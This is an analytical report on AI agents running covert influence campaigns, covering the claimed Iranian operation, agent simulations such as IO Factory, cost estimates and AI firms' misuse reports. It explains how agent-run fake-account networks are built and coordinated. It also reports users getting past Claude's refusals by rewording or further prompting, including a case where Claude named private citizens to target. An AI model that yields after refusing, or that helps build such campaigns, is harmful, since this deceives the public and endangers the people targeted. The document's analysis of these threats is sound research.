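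If the officials who spoke to the Times are right, some Iranian operators had delegated this work to AI agents by the first half of 2026, while others were still writing posts themselves. That is plausible because several Iranian bodies run such campaigns and may use different methods. In a July analysis of the same six months, Recorded Future concluded that AI had very likely not given Iran new capabilities. But its analysts worked from public sources and published two months before the Times's article.

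Agents could also make the next campaign harder to attribute. The stray Farsi character and the shared posting habits in the Clemson network came from human operators. Recorded Future expects automation to remove many such clues, including working hours, holidays and language errors. Investigators would then depend more on technical records and on intelligence that only governments can collect.

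## How can AI agents run a network of fake accounts?

Nobody has published the software behind the Iranian accounts, so its design is unknown. But researchers have built simulated social networks in which AI agents run influence campaigns, and have described how those agents work. Two operations from Israel also give some idea of how such software performs on real platforms.

### One agent

A language model retains no memory between requests. For it to pass as the same person for months, software has to store that person's identity and past activity and include them in every request. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that were each built from a persona, a memory of past interactions and a policy for choosing actions.

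The agents in a larger simulator, which Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, described in August, repeat a cycle of five steps. For an invented student in Atlanta who runs a meme page, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Observe.** The software collects what the account can see, such as new posts from accounts it follows, search results and trending topics.
2. **Select.** It combines those posts with the student's biography, recent history and the campaign's goal, and asks the model to pick one action from a list. The model might choose to comment on a post about immigration. A separate request then produces the comment.
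3. **Validate.** Ordinary code checks the choice against fixed rules. In the simulator, these rules stop agents from posting campaign material before the planned phase. A real operator could use the same step to catch a comment that contradicts the student's biography.
4. **Commit.** The software posts the comment.
5. **Record.** It saves what happened, and the next cycle starts from there.

The fourth step is much easier in a simulation than in real life. After approving a comment, the simulator adds it to a database. On Instagram, the software would have to operate an app or website that Meta controls and changes without notice, using an account that Meta may have locked.

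People write the agents' goal, personas, list of permitted actions and rules, so the model makes fewer of the decisions than the word "autonomous" suggests. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, the model wrote the content, but a random number generator partly determined which kind of action an agent took.

### Scripted bots and chatbots

When a senator posts about the border, a scripted bot might detect the word "border" and reply with one of twenty stored slogans. Such a bot is fast and cheap to run, but it would post the same slogan under a news report about a bookstore chain called Border. Meta found this older method in a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, where one cluster of accounts posted identical messages within a very short time.

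A person with a chatbot can work faster. They paste in the senator's post, ask for a sarcastic reply in the voice of a student, correct it and post it. The writing takes seconds, but the person still has to find the post, decide that it deserves a reply, switch to the right account and come back later to see who answered. An influence operation can also use a chatbot, without an agent, for work that never appears on a platform. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, wrote that Iranian state propagandists had planned the supreme leader's funeral with help from Anthropic's Claude, and had also had it write doctrine for their influence work.

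An AI agent takes over finding posts, deciding which to answer, switching between accounts and returning to earlier conversations. An operator who uses a chatbot can write many more comments, but still has to do these other tasks, which limits how many accounts they can manage.

These methods overlap in practice, since a script can call a language model for the text and leave everything else fixed. Someone who sees only the finished comments would have trouble telling which method produced them.

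### Coordinating many agents

Hundreds of agents that each run this cycle alone must be coordinated to form a campaign, and the simulations show several ways to do this. The simplest is to give every agent the same goal. The operator can also tell the agents which accounts belong to their teammates, or let them confer at intervals. In *IO Factory*, a separate "manager" program with no public account reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends private guidance to the agents.

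In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect that one adversary could run thousands of personas this way. The article is partly a forecast, and many of its claims about swarms are qualified with "could" or "may".

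Orlando and colleagues tested how much coordination the agents need. They put 50 agents on a simulated version of X, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Ten were campaign agents that had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half leaned toward the candidate's side and half against it. The researchers ran the 50-round simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the campaign agents were told only their goal. In the second, they were also told who their teammates were. In the third, they also held a discussion every five rounds, and another agent then turned their proposals into a ranked list of five strategies.

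| | Goal only | Teammates known | Regular discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary agents' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary agents' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

When the agents knew who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as closely as when they held regular discussions. Orlando and colleagues concluded that a campaign may not need a command structure, because agents that recognize one another will imitate and promote whatever seems to be working.

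That conclusion may be too strong. According to the main text, nobody gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordination, but according to the appendix, the prompt in the teammate condition included "explicit instructions for coordination." If the appendix is right, the agents may have promoted their teammates partly because they were instructed to. The simulation also had only ten campaign agents, so nearly everyone was soon connected to everyone else and the discussions could add little.

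Even so, the experiment shows that coordination takes little effort. A list of names and a sentence or two of instructions were enough to make ten agents act as a team.

### From accounts to adjustment

*IO Factory* divides a campaign into ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation. Six tasks make up most of the work on a real platform, and agents are much better at some of them than at others.

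#### Getting accounts

According to Frenkel and colleagues, the agents in the 2026 campaigns opened their own accounts. An agent can fill in a form as often as needed, but platforms defend registration heavily, and a language model's fluency is little help if the platform rejects the account.

Operators can also buy accounts from account farms, businesses that make fake accounts in bulk. The supply is large. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be stored until they were old enough to be useful. The network in France and Spain that promoted Russian interests seems to have obtained some of its profiles from account farms.

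Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker that the United States has blacklisted, founded IntelEye in Tel Aviv in 2023. The company, whose agents ran on DeepSeek, bought 10,000 accounts, but only about 1,000 worked. Its co-founder Maor Sellek did not explain why. The platforms may have disabled the rest, or the seller may have cheated the company.

The agents used the working accounts to comment on other people's posts to boost engagement, but Sellek said they had little success, The Jerusalem Post reported. A US official told the Times that the agents also responded to discussions of Israel's national elections, due in October.

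It is unclear whether this was defensive research, as Sellek maintained. The agents posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, which is consistent with a test, since a tester has no reason to care who wins. It is also consistent with an attempt to inflame an argument or a demonstration for customers. But if IntelEye wanted only to learn what DeepSeek's agents could do, it could have used a closed simulation, as the academic researchers did. Instead, it ran them among real voters before an election. Sellek's modest description of the results also calls for caution, because IntelEye denies trying to influence anybody and so has a reason to play them down.

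#### Building personas

Generative AI has made it easy to create a detailed persona. Meta described a Russian network whose invented analysts and journalists had AI-generated profile photos, matching videos of them speaking to the camera, biographies and research papers. They supposedly worked for a fictitious think tank, the "International Burke Institute".

An agent can maintain such a persona over time. Before it mentions the Atlanta student's roommate in June, it can look up what the student said about her in March. This can fail if the software doesn't find the right memory among thousands or if the model uses it incorrectly. The published simulations don't test this over such long periods. The one by Orlando and colleagues had only 50 rounds.

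Good personas do not attract an audience by themselves. The Burke Institute network spent about $6,400 on ads, but its Pages had only about 200 followers, as did its Instagram accounts.

#### Writing posts

Language models are especially good at writing a campaign's narratives and posts, provided they do not refuse. In *IO Factory*, a model first drafts a set of narratives, each with a core message, emotional hooks, keywords and templates. The agents then use these to write their posts.

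The campaign agents' weakness is that their posts are very similar. Orlando and colleagues measured how close the agents' posts were in meaning, on a scale where identical posts score 1. Campaign agents' posts scored around 0.9 in all three conditions, while ordinary agents' posts scored just over 0.6. The same model wrote both sets of posts, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. The campaign agents probably sounded alike because they had the same goal and nearly the same instructions.

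Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI agents to write in different styles, which would help them evade detectors that look for copied text. That may be possible with more effort, but the simulated agents did not vary their style on their own. Real activists who share a cause also repeat one another, so similar posts suggest that accounts are fake but don't prove it.

#### Reaching people

Adding more agents does not necessarily bring a campaign a larger audience. In the simulation, nearly all the re-shares by agents that knew their teammates were of one another's posts, which made the campaign look busy. Ordinary agents re-shared the campaign's posts somewhat more often, but the variety of ordinary agents who engaged with it did not grow.

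Schroeder and colleagues use the 2016 Twitter operation by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that employed people to run fake accounts, to show how cost and speed limit operations run by people. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content. But AI agents would not necessarily have solved this problem. If most of a campaign's audience is a small group who already like such material, posting ten times as much may only give the same group more to read.

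Agents could help by choosing better places to post. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that they could map a social network, identify receptive communities and write for each one. Software could try this for hundreds of communities, while a person can manage only a handful. Their success would depend on the data they could see, and an outsider sees much less of the network on a real platform than a researcher sees in a simulation.

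#### Replying

An agent differs most from a scripted bot in its replies, because a useful reply has to fit what somebody else just wrote. Replies can also make an account look popular, which was their purpose in the commercial Israeli network that Meta removed.

The network had 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Meta judged that it probably worked for several clients. It targeted audiences in eight countries, including France before the 2026 municipal elections, and a small cluster of its accounts targeted the New York mayoral race. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organizations and activists. The operators used automated commenters to get the platform to show the main accounts' posts to more people. They called this tactic "Mother-Child", presumably with the main account as the mother and the commenters as the children.

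The comments were relevant to the posts because the operators had connected their software to an AI company's API, which lets one program send requests to another. The software sent new posts to the company's model, which returned suitable comments. About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts. Meta did not report how many followed because of the comments, so it is hard to judge how well the tactic worked.

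Meta did not describe the commenting accounts as agents, and they may not have been. But it used this network as its example of the "technically significant development" that the Times later quoted in its article on agents. The posts to comment on were already selected, so the software needed a model only to write the comments. A fairly simple script could have handled the rest, which means an operation can be highly automated even when a model makes few decisions.

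Arguing with strangers is harder for an agent than praising a teammate's post. A stranger may ask which neighborhood the student lives in, suggest a phone call or try to trick the account into revealing its instructions. The agent has to respond in public, where one absurd answer can expose the persona. Neither Meta nor The Jerusalem Post described how the Israeli accounts handled such challenges.

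#### Adjusting the campaign

In theory, the agents' greatest advantage is that they can test messages quickly and on a large scale. A team of people might compare two versions of a message and wait until the following week to discuss the results. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms of agents that run millions of such comparisons and spread the most effective versions faster than people could.

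In the simulation's logs, one agent wanted to re-share a post because it had "already gained engagement from several teammates". It was treating engagement from its own side as evidence of success. If every agent does this, the campaign gets better at producing posts that its own accounts engage with. An operator could exclude those accounts from the count, but even real likes and comments are a poor measure of whether anyone has changed their mind, partly because people often comment on a post because they hate it.

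### A simulation with 1,000 campaign agents

Olejnik and colleagues tried to connect all these stages and measure the effect on an audience. Three of them also co-wrote the article on swarms. Their main experiments used 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 campaign agents, with the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. They paired each run with a baseline that had the same civilians but no campaign agents or manager, and repeated every pair 13 times. One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. A separate one tried to reduce trust in public institutions.

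Every civilian had a score from 0 to 10 for each opinion. When a civilian encountered a relevant post, a language model acting as a judge rated it, and a fixed formula changed the score:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × the civilian's own weight × repetition × rate for that opinion × direction × the judge's confidence

Because the formula multiplies these factors, there is no change if any of them is zero. The repetition factor shrinks each time a civilian sees the same post again, down to a set minimum. If it halved each time, for example, a third viewing would count a quarter as much as the first.

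The researchers then subtracted the change in the baseline from the change in the run with campaign agents. If trust fell by 0.5 points with the agents and by 0.2 without them, the campaign's effect would be 0.3 points. The measured effects were:

- 0.130 points for trust in Russia
- 0.132 points for support for eating insects
- 0.336 points for distrust of public institutions

All three were statistically significant, though small on a ten-point scale. About half of the civilians had a recorded interaction with a campaign agent, but they seldom shared the campaign's material.

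Olejnik and colleagues repeatedly point out that these numbers do not predict what would happen to real people. The formula assumes that a persuasive post from a trusted source moves opinion, so a campaign that shows civilians such posts is almost guaranteed to have an effect. The same model both wrote the propaganda and rated how persuasive it was. There was also one campaign agent for every ten civilians, a far higher ratio than any network could achieve on Instagram.

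The experiment is better evidence of whether the software can run a campaign. Agents and a manager program completed all ten phases, from studying the audience to reviewing the results, without a person choosing individual posts. The software also handled a run with 10,000 campaign agents and 100,000 simulated civilians. The claim that agents handled "every stage" of a real campaign is therefore technically plausible, although the simulator supplied the accounts and never tried to remove them.

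### What scale costs

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* refers to hundreds of agents but gives no figures for their workload. An invented example can show what such numbers might mean. Suppose that an operator has 300 agents, that each runs five accounts, and that each account performs ten actions a day, such as a post, a comment or a like:

300 agents × 5 accounts × 10 actions = 15,000 actions a day

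Operators of AI models usually measure use in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If each action takes 5,000 tokens, mostly for reading the feed and the persona's history, and an open-weight model costs $0.50 per million tokens, the campaign would use 75 million tokens a day and cost about $38. Both figures are assumptions, and prices vary a lot between models. An agent that operates a website click by click might need ten model requests per action, which would raise the daily cost to about $375.

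An estimate based on the hardware that Orlando and colleagues used is more pessimistic. They needed about an hour on two graphics processors to run one round with 50 agents. If one agent's turn counts as one action, 15,000 actions a day would take 300 rounds, or 600 processor-hours. That would keep 25 processors busy around the clock and cost $1,200 a day at an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour. A commercial operator would probably need less processor time, since research software is seldom built for speed.

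If people did the same work by hand, they might need two minutes per action to read a post, think of a reply in character and switch accounts. At that rate, the 15,000 actions would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, every day. With five-day weeks, the operation would need a staff of nearly 90. If chatbots cut the time to one minute per action, it would still need about 45 people. Even the $1,200 estimate comes to less than $20 for each of the 63 shifts.

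Besides the model, an operator has to pay for accounts and staff. If only one purchased account in ten worked, as happened to IntelEye, the operator would have to buy 15,000 to get 1,500 working ones, and the platforms would keep removing them. Somebody also has to build the software, fix it when a website changes and check what the agents are posting. At 30 seconds each, one person could check one in twenty of the agents' actions in a little over six hours. "Minimal human interaction" could well mean that a few people do this work and nobody writes the posts.

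Agents save much less work in a small network. At ten actions per account, the 35 accounts in the Iranian network that Meta removed would perform 350 actions a day. Two people could do that by hand in a normal workday, since it would take just under 12 hours of work in total.

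## How much of the Iranian campaign did AI agents run?

The public evidence doesn't establish how much of the campaign AI agents ran. Unnamed US officials told the Times that agents had handled every stage of the campaigns it described. Meta, which probably removed the same Iranian network, reported only that AI had generated some of the network's content. A few people could have run the network's 35 accounts by hand, so its size doesn't show whether agents ran it.

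### What the officials' claim covers

By "every stage," the officials meant the stages from creating the fake accounts to coordinating their messages, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. People had already chosen the audience and the model and built the agents. They may also have checked the agents' work, since "minimal human interaction" still means some. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar division of labor in hacking operations that ran with little supervision, where people still picked the targets and reviewed the results.

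The claim about Iran is even narrower. The Times calls the Iranian accounts "agent-generated" and "AI-created", which would be accurate even if agents had only opened the accounts and people had then run them as ordinary meme pages.

### What Meta reported

Meta's case study attributes the network's actions to "operators", but Meta also used that word for the people behind the Israeli network with automated commenters, so it doesn't rule out agents. The case study also doesn't mention automation, which is more informative because Meta did report automated accounts in the Israeli network and "scripting signals" in the one run from Ukraine and Bulgaria.

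Meta didn't mention AI agents, though it had good opportunities to. The same chapter discusses AI in influence operations at length, and a network of Iranian AI agents posing as Americans would have been an obvious example. Meta also gave the story to Axios before publishing the report, but Axios described AI only as a way of making content and judged that the tactics weren't especially novel. Meta probably didn't know of any agents or didn't think there were any, though it may have left them out at the request of law enforcement.

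The statement that "some" of the content was AI-generated sets only a minimum. Elsewhere in the chapter, Meta wrote that every network in the report had used some generative AI "that we could identify". AI use is hard to identify in a one-line caption, so the true share could be higher. The statement also doesn't show whether a person or a program posted the content, since an agent can post a meme that a person made.

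#### Meta's statement about agents

In a separate chapter on AI and security, Meta called the rapid growth of AI agents "a qualitative shift", but wrote that it had not yet seen threat actors deploy them "extensively at scale". It said human, technical and organizational bottlenecks still limited full automation, much as they do in legitimate businesses.

Meta's statement is evidence that agent-run networks were not yet common on Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't contradict the officials. They described crude campaigns and said this was one of the first times agents had done such work, and a network of 35 accounts is not extensive. Meta's report also mainly covers the first half of 2026, while the Times reported that IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, ran its campaign over the summer.

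#### The "technically significant development"

The Times quoted a different passage from Meta's report, about automation in general. Meta wrote that threat actors were experimenting with AI and other software to automate how they create and distribute content, and that it had disrupted "multiple networks" of this kind. Its only example was the commercial Israeli operation with the automated commenters. The Iranian network could be one of the others, but Meta didn't say so.

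The Times also shortened the passage in a way that changes its meaning. It quoted Meta as saying that automated systems could produce and distribute content with "minimal human intervention", but left out the words that follow, "per unit of output". Suppose three people each spend eight hours supervising software that posts a total of 14,400 comments. Each comment takes an average of only six seconds of human attention, but the operation still requires three people working a full day.

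### The evidence for each task

The Times and Meta give different amounts of detail about each part of the work. In the table, "all campaigns" marks claims the Times made about the four campaigns as a group.

| Task | The Times | Meta and Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts | Agents did it (all campaigns); the Iranian accounts were "agent-generated" | No information on who or what opened them |
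| Inventing personas | The accounts posed as everyday Americans | Activists, students and designers; no mention of AI |
| Making posts | Agents filled the accounts with posts (all campaigns) | AI generated some of the content |
| Tagging journalists and politicians | The accounts did it; nothing on who chose the names | The personas did it |
| Sending private messages | Not mentioned | Operators did it |
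| Coordinating messages | Agents did it (all campaigns) | Not mentioned |

The claim that agents opened the accounts has the best support, because it is the only one the Times applied specifically to Iran. Agents were probably least useful for private messages. There can't have been many prominent politicians and news outlets worth approaching, and one strange message could have exposed a persona that had taken months to build. A careful operator would have written those messages personally, or at least read them before they went out.

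The number of agents is also hard to reconcile with the size of the Iranian network. The Times reported hundreds of agents across the four campaigns. If Iran had used even 100 of them on the 35-account network that Meta removed, there would have been almost three agents per account, although one agent can easily run several accounts. Iran may have used far fewer agents or had many more accounts. Agents could also have tried to open thousands of accounts that Meta's systems blocked at registration, which Meta's count probably wouldn't include.

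The follower counts are weak evidence that people ran the Iranian accounts. The 31 Instagram accounts had about 2,560 followers each, compared with an average of about 240 for the 1,044 accounts in the automated Israeli network. If people ran the Iranian accounts, one would expect a small number of popular ones. But many of the Israeli accounts existed only to comment on other accounts' posts, so people would have had little reason to follow them.

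### What similar operations were doing

Other operations from about the same time still relied heavily on people. Anthropic banned three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. They had Claude write operating manuals, systems of personas and schedules for amplifying posts. One was connected to a "content factory" called Manjanegh, or "Catapult", where dozens of activists repackaged reports from Iran's security services. AI did much of the planning there, but people did much of the work that the Times's sources attributed to agents in the campaign they described.

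Russian and Chinese operators don't seem to have switched to agents in large numbers either. Two Six Technologies, a company that studies online manipulation, found that posts from Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X fell by half between 2024 and 2026. Each country's number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000, with no major increase. The company concluded that the operators were probably using AI to make better content, and were not widely using agents to create accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese operation, aimed mainly at Americans, whose users probably worked on a company's social media team.

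This makes a fully automated Iranian campaign only slightly less likely. The officials said such campaigns were new, so there would probably be few others to find. And at least one group with fewer resources than the Iranian state was already using agents extensively. Anthropic found that people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, shared an AI agent that kept producing content without a person directing each session.

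### How both accounts could be true

At least three explanations would reconcile the officials' claim with Meta's report. They could all be true, but each suggests that different evidence may come out later.

#### The officials had evidence that Meta lacked

US intelligence agencies helped investigate the campaigns, and they can get evidence that a social media company can't, such as the operators' messages or a copy of their software. They may also have known about Iranian accounts on X or TikTok. Meta told Axios that it had shared information with US law enforcement, but it didn't mention receiving any.

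If this is what happened, the Iranian network was probably larger than 35 accounts, and another platform may eventually publish accounts that share its personas or servers. An indictment or a government advisory could also name the model and describe how the agents worked, but no agency has published those details. The Times's figure of nearly 80,000 followers is slight evidence against this explanation, because Instagram accounts for almost all of them. But the reporters could have combined Meta's follower count with intelligence about the agents.

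#### Meta saw the accounts but not the software

A platform can record that an account logged in, wrote a caption and tagged a senator, but it can't directly see whether a person or a program decided to do so. According to Anthropic, a social media site usually notices an operation once its content is circulating, while an AI company may see people building it. If Iran ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company could have seen that use.

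In that case Meta's records should still contain traces of agents. The accounts might have posted at all hours, acted at suspiciously regular intervals or written captions that were too similar, as the campaign agents did in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues. Meta could check the timing, and outside researchers with access to the removed posts could compare the captions.

Meta found out how the Israeli network's software worked and knew the operators' private name for the tactic. It didn't explain how it learned this, and it may have been lucky. But because Meta can sometimes identify the software behind accounts, its silence about Iranian software is some evidence that the Iranian campaign didn't use anything similar.

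#### The general description fits some campaigns better than others

The officials were summarizing several campaigns, and their summary seems to fit at least one of them badly. IntelEye's co-founder said in The Jerusalem Post that it bought its accounts instead of having agents open them. The summary may also fit Iran's campaign badly, if agents opened accounts and posted some of the memes while people did the rest.

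If so, evidence about the individual campaigns should show large differences between them. Most of the "hundreds" of agents would belong to one or two campaigns, and Iran's share would be small. The Times's passage about Iran is vaguer about agents than the article's opening, as one would expect in that case.

People with knowledge of the campaigns called all of them "crude", but Meta called the Iranian network's methods of hiding its origins "sophisticated". This may be another sign that the general description fits some campaigns better than others. It is weak evidence, because Meta called many of the networks in its report sophisticated, and a campaign can hide its location well and still post crude memes.

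Uneven fit is the simplest of these explanations. It requires no undisclosed evidence, and IntelEye's campaign is an example of it. Agents probably did some of the work in the Iranian campaign, most likely including opening accounts, and people probably did more than the Times's opening paragraphs imply. This is a guess based on little evidence, and if the officials have seen the software, they know much more than anyone reading Meta's report.

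### Was it the first of its kind?

Frenkel and colleagues called the campaigns "first-of-their-kind" in their headline and opening sentence, but the officials said only "one of the first times". Earlier cases support the officials' more cautious wording.

#### Anthropic's 2025 case

In spring 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run political personas for clients. According to Candid.Technology, a technology news site, the service had more than 100 personas, which engaged with thousands of real accounts. The personas supported or undermined European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati interests, depending on the client. Claude wrote the content and decided when the personas would comment on, like or share other people's posts.

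Before the Iranian campaign, a model was therefore already choosing what fake accounts did, and it did so for almost three times as many personas as Meta's Iranian network had accounts. That rules out the broadest version of the "first" claim but not a narrower one, because the people behind the service seem to have set up the infrastructure themselves before they put the accounts to work, and they depended on a closed model.

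#### GoLaxy

Documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company, had also drawn attention to automated propaganda by then. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare, discussed the company as an example of China's "AI-driven" influence operations.

"AI-driven" could mean that agents ran the accounts, or that AI helped employees choose targets and write posts. Company documents can be good evidence of what a firm wanted to build or sell, but firms exaggerate. The operators of a Malaysian election-manipulation platform, which Anthropic linked to an Istanbul technology company, marketed it as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had reached real communities. The GoLaxy documents show that the idea of an AI-driven campaign predates 2026, but they are weaker evidence than the Claude case that somebody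 had already let a model run the accounts.

#### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Several other operations had automated large parts of the work at around the same time. Anthropic disrupted these three between December 2025 and August 2026:

- The MEK-linked group had its agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. The group also used an automated pipeline to run Instagram accounts. But a committee approved content, so people remained closely involved.
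- One man or woman in rural Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request false stories from Claude in fixed batches, each with 15 headlines and three detailed stories. Another script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. Anthropic called the operation semi-autonomous. It needed little supervision, but mostly because it repeated the same steps, so it was closer to a script than to an agent.
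- The Malaysian platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts. Its software made new accounts look active for a while before using them, and customers could set how many artificial views a politician should receive. Claude helped build and run the network, but Anthropic didn't describe how much the model decided from day to day.

Anthropic didn't give starting dates for most of this activity, so it's unclear which operations began before Iran's. But several unrelated groups were approaching full automation at the same time, which makes it hard to call any of them the first.

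Running a model on one's own computers wasn't new either. OpenAI had described a Chinese operation that used "locally deployed AI models" and thousands of fake accounts, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials*. That operation also had hundreds of staff, whose work agents would replace.

#### What would still be new

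If the officials are right, the Iranian campaign combined features that no earlier case clearly has together. It would have been state-backed, with agents running on a model that no company could switch off and doing everything from opening the accounts to coordinating the messages. Having agents open the accounts is the rarest of these features. The people behind the 2025 service apparently prepared their own accounts, and IntelEye bought them.

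The size of the audience would be less new, since the automated Israeli network had about three times as many Instagram followers as the Iranian one, though far fewer per account. Nearly 80,000 followers would still be a good result for agents, because Anthropic found that most of the content from the influence operations it disrupted drew little or no authentic engagement. But the pages may have done well because people were running them.

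## Why does it matter that the models were open-weight?

If the Iranian operators ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company could monitor their use of it or cut them off. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, have repeatedly caught Iranian propagandists from what they typed into those models. But banned operators kept their websites and manuals, and at least one group came back. The main loss to defenders when operators use an open-weight model is therefore a good source of evidence, since bans don't reliably stop a campaign.

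### Kyle Chan's argument

According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, Chan said that no company can shut down an open model because people can run it on private hardware. Once operators have downloaded the model, they can run it without contacting its maker again, so the maker has no account to close and no record of their requests. The article's summary of Chan's remarks does not mention the lack of records.

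How much this matters depends on where the model runs. Many people who use open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, which has some of the same powers as the maker of a closed model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model, rented from a host | Open-weight model, operator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the requests? | The maker | The host | Only the operator |
| Who can cut off access? | The maker | The host, but the operator can go to another | Nobody |
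| Who controls the safeguards? | The maker | The host, or an operator who supplies an altered copy | The operator |

The reprint has no information about where Iran ran its model. If the operators rented it from a company, that company may have records of the campaign, but it could be in a country that wouldn't share them with American investigators.

The "new level of autonomy" that Chan attributed to open models could mean the operator's independence from the AI company or the agent's independence from human supervision, but his reason supports only the first. Agents built on closed models were already working with little supervision. Anthropic described hacking operations in which groups of agents built on Claude worked against several victims at once, for hours or days at a time. Iran's choice of an open-weight model is therefore not evidence that its agents worked more independently.

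### How much do safeguards matter?

The officials said that operators had removed the open-weight models' safeguards in most of the campaigns. Once the safeguards are gone, it matters little how often the original model refused harmful requests. A test of an unmodified Chinese model would show what a casual user could get from it, but not what these operators could get from their modified version.

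Safeguards may not have been an obstacle to much of the Iranian campaign's content. A request for a sarcastic caption about Republicans in the voice of a student in Atlanta could come from a real student, and a model that refused it would be annoying and politically biased. Safeguards are more relevant to opening fake accounts in bulk, which has fewer innocent explanations.

Closed models' safeguards also fail fairly often. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes several cases in which Claude refused a request and the user got something similar anyway:

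- Two units linked to Iranian security agencies used 16 accounts to build surveillance tools. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but not many of the requests for surveillance software. One result was a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that harvested the identities of social media users.
- A user linked to Chinese police asked for a weekly report on suppressing dissent. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens to target.
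- When Claude balked at requests from the operators of the Malaysian election platform, they negotiated milder wording and went on building.

A closed model's maker has another chance to catch what its safeguards miss, because it can look at many requests together. OpenAI (2025) described an approach based on patterns of behavior "rather than isolated model interactions". A request for one sarcastic caption looks ordinary, but a user who asks in Persian for hundreds of them, in the voices of a dozen Americans, is much easier to recognize as part of an influence operation. The maker of an open-weight model can train it to refuse, but can't monitor requests this way when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

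### What OpenAI and Anthropic caught

#### Storm-2035, 2024–2025

In August 2024, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write for Storm-2035, the Iranian group behind fake American news sites. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the users had ChatGPT write articles for five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets. They also had it write short comments for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram, sometimes by rewriting other people's posts. Some comments attacked Kamala Harris and others attacked Donald Trump, and the accounts also posted about fashion and beauty.

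According to the Times article, Iran misused "agents" from companies like OpenAI that month. But OpenAI's statement describes people using a chatbot to write text and doesn't mention agents.

OpenAI had help from a Microsoft report published a week earlier, and passed its own findings to the government, political campaigns and other companies. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) says that Meta then confirmed the Instagram account's Iranian connection. So evidence from inside an AI company helped a platform identify an account. This couldn't have happened in this way if the operators had run a model on their own machines.

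The bans didn't remove the websites or the X accounts, which OpenAI doesn't control, or keep the operators away from ChatGPT for long. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reported five more bans. The users of the banned accounts had written tweets and articles that appeared on sites or accounts linked to Storm-2035 or to IUVM, the media group that the US Justice Department tied to the Revolutionary Guard.

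By June 2025 OpenAI had caught Storm-2035 again. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the users wrote prompts in Persian, usually asking for about a dozen tweets at a time, and that the comments OpenAI traced appeared only on X. The users had also become more careful to keep different lines of work apart, which would have limited how much OpenAI could learn from catching any one group of accounts.

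The X accounts in the June case posed as people in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many had profile pictures of young women, and the accounts promoted causes including Latino rights, Scottish independence and Irish reunification. The network that Murray and Linvill exposed in 2026 had very similar personas and causes, but they found no sign that a language model had written its posts. If the same people ran both sets of accounts, they may have gone back to writing by hand after losing ChatGPT. This is speculative, but people arguing about open and closed models tend to overlook the possibility that an operator who loses one model might stop using any.

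#### State propagandists, 2026

Anthropic published its report on September 10, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), eight days before the Times's article. The three accounts that belonged to Iranian propagandists gave Anthropic an unusually clear view of who was using them. It tied each to a named institution:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of Iran's culture ministry
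- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room out of a seminary in Mashhad
- the Bina Cultural Observatory, which belongs to the Islamic Propaganda Organization

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they gave themselves away by repeatedly mentioning their locations, employers and jobs in conversation. Some of the documents they had Claude write also carried their institution's name in the footer. Anthropic checked these details against public sources.

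The users had Claude write in six languages and planned to cover 20. During the war, one operation attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including Brookings, CSIS and RAND. The user at the culture ministry's organization wrote that the role of its attachés abroad should be "not to be the narrator, but the director" of Iran's stories, meaning that other people should appear to be telling them.

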